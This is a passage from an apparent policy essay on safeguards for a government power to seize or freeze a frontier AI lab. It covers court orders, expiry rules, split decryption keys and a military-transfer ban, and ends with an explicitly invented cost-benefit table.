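| Split access keys | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly | No | Minutes to hours |
| Ban on military transfer | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | None |

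**Approval by several bodies** protects a lab only if they are independent of one another. If the president can dismiss the heads of three agencies, the president may control all three votes. Congress could still require a supermajority of all the seats on a board, filled or not, so that a president would gain nothing by leaving some empty. The Congressional Research Service considers supermajority and quorum rules an option after *Slaughter* but warns that they could slow an agency down or stop it from acting. A president might also fill the minority seats with allies who were nominally independent. The votes would have to come after a short freeze on the weights.

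**A court order** is a better check on a false trigger because the president cannot fire the judge. But if officials apply for the order in secret, the judge hears only their side. The federal court that approves national-security surveillance normally works this way and rejects few applications outright. An AI law could give a security-cleared lawyer the job of opposing every application without telling the lab. That lawyer should also see alarms from other labs that officials had dismissed, to help expose selective enforcement. Preparing the opposing case might take a few hours, which is tolerable if nobody at the lab knows about the application. If officials only threatened a lab with receivership and it gave in, they would not need to apply for an order, so no court would learn of the threat.

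**Automatic expiry** has been weaker in practice than it sounds. *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" in which constitutions explain in detail how an emergency begins but not how it ends. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of legislative veto in 1983. Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto.

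The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would have emergency powers lapse within about 20 days unless Congress approved them. Each later extension would need another vote and last at most a year. For an AI lab, 20 days would be enough to secure the weights but probably not to repair a dangerous model. Officials could also end one takeover and begin another when the next alarm came, so the law should forbid a second takeover on substantially the same evidence. If Congress didn't vote in time, the founders would regain control of the model even if they were still trying to misuse it.

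**Growing majorities** would make each extension harder to get than the last. Bruce Ackerman proposed this in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), after the September 11 attacks. A president could respond immediately to an attack but would need support from a larger share of legislators as the emergency went on. Suppose an AI law required 51 of 100 senators for the first extension, 60 for the second and 70 for the third. A president whose party held 53 seats could get the first extension with the party's own votes but would need seven opposition senators for the second.

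An ordinary law could not guarantee this arrangement, because a later Congress could repeal it by a simple majority with the president's signature. In a control failure, a higher vote threshold would also make it easier for the founders to return. If 62 senators wanted to keep them out and the law required only 51 votes, the founders would have to turn 12 of those senators. If it required 60, they would have to turn only three, whose messages they might already have read.

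**Custody without use or retraining** limits what anyone could gain by abusing the power. The receiver could guard the weights and keep the existing service running for customers, but could not give officials special access or change the model. Auditors could check part of this with a hash, a short code computed from the entire file of weights that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one of them. For example, if the copy serving hospitals had the same hash every day, nobody had retrained it.

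A matching hash does not show what has happened to other copies, or whether the receiver has added instructions to customers' requests, which can change a model's answers without changing its weights. Engineers may also need to retrain the model after a safety failure. A judge could approve each repair once outside experts had tested the result, but waiting a few days is a serious problem if attackers are already exploiting the fault. The lab could switch to an older model in the meantime. Restricting changes to the model would also make threats less useful, because officials could not count on full use of it if the lab refused to cooperate. They could still threaten to fire the lab's managers.

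**Split access keys** would make the rule harder to break. The weights could be encrypted and the key divided among five holders, so that any three could unlock the weights together but any two would learn nothing about the key. In a simpler version with two holders, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point could lie on countless lines. To require three holders, the designers use a curve that takes three points to determine.

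If officials put pressure on five holders, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of giving way, officials have about a 6 per cent chance of getting the three they need. In an emergency where each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable, the chance of reaching at least three is still 99 per cent. But if three holders work for agencies whose heads the president can dismiss, splitting the key gives little protection. A court, the lab's independent trustee and an inspector reporting to Congress would be a better group.

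An ally could also hold a share of the key. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* values an international project partly because it could stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship, and a foreign key holder would provide a modest version of that safeguard. But splitting the key doesn't protect the unlocked copies that serve customers, and whoever controls the machines running them may be able to use the model for something else.

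**A ban on military transfer** removes an obvious motive for a takeover and causes no delay at the start. If it covered only the weights, the armed forces could easily get around it by paying for access like any other customer. The law would also have to bar the receiver from offering them new services or better terms than they had before. Even then, the police or an intelligence agency could misuse the model against legislators without the military's help. A total ban on government customers would prevent that but might cut off public hospitals. It also would not affect any copies the Pentagon already had on its own systems.

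None of these safeguards does much about threats. Congress could require officials to log every conversation with a lab about a possible takeover and send the log to an inspector. It could also make it a crime to link a takeover to a model's outputs or a lab's political views. Enforcement would still depend on employees reporting improper threats, because an official who made one would be unlikely to log it.

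### Does the power prevent more misuse than it enables?

A takeover power reduces misuse overall only if it prevents more harm by insiders than it makes possible for the government. In symbols:

p × d × H > q × (1 − s) × G

On the left, p is the chance that insiders attempt serious misuse that existing law would not stop, d is the chance that a takeover stops them in time, and H is the harm they would otherwise do. On the right, q is the chance that officials try to abuse the new power, s is the chance that the safeguards stop them, and G is the harm if the officials succeed.

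Nobody knows these values. The numbers below are invented, cover a period of ten years and measure harm in arbitrary units.

| Invented case | p | d | H | q | s | G | Harm prevented | Harm enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, weak safeguards | 2% | 30% | 100 | 3% | 50% | 100 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Takeover, strong safeguards | 2% | 25% | 100 | 3% | 90% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The same, but government misuse is worse | 2% | 25% | 100 | 3% | 90% | 300 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
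| Freeze only, strong safeguards | 2% | 20% | 100 | 3% | 90% | 60 | 0.4 | 0.18 |

With weak safeguards, the power in this example does more harm than good. With stronger safeguards it does more good than harm, even though the extra delay lets a few more insiders succeed. But if misuse by a government would be three times as harmful, because it also has soldiers and prosecutors, those stronger safeguards are no longer enough, and they would have to stop more than 94 per cent of attempts.

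A freeze does better than a full takeover under the same pessimistic assumption. It stops fewer insiders, but officials never get to run the model, so the harm they can do is mostly limited to threats and disruption. In the example, the assumed harm falls from 300 to 60. If officials could secretly copy the weights during a freeze, much of that advantage would disappear.

The value of q should include only the abuse that the law makes easier. A president willing to ignore the courts could send soldiers to a data centre without any AI law. But with a law in place, cloud companies that would refuse an unlawful order might obey one that looked lawful. The lab's resolution plan would also show where to find every copy of the weights, so better preparation, which raises d, can also raise q.

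The inequality leaves out the benefits of a takeover in a safety or financial failure. A receiver who kept hospitals running after a lab's bankruptcy might do a lot of good without preventing any misuse. But that receiver would also hold the weights, so the risks on the right-hand side would still apply. Congress would also need to restrict what a bankrupt lab's receiver could do with the lab's models, even if nobody had accused the founders of misusing them.
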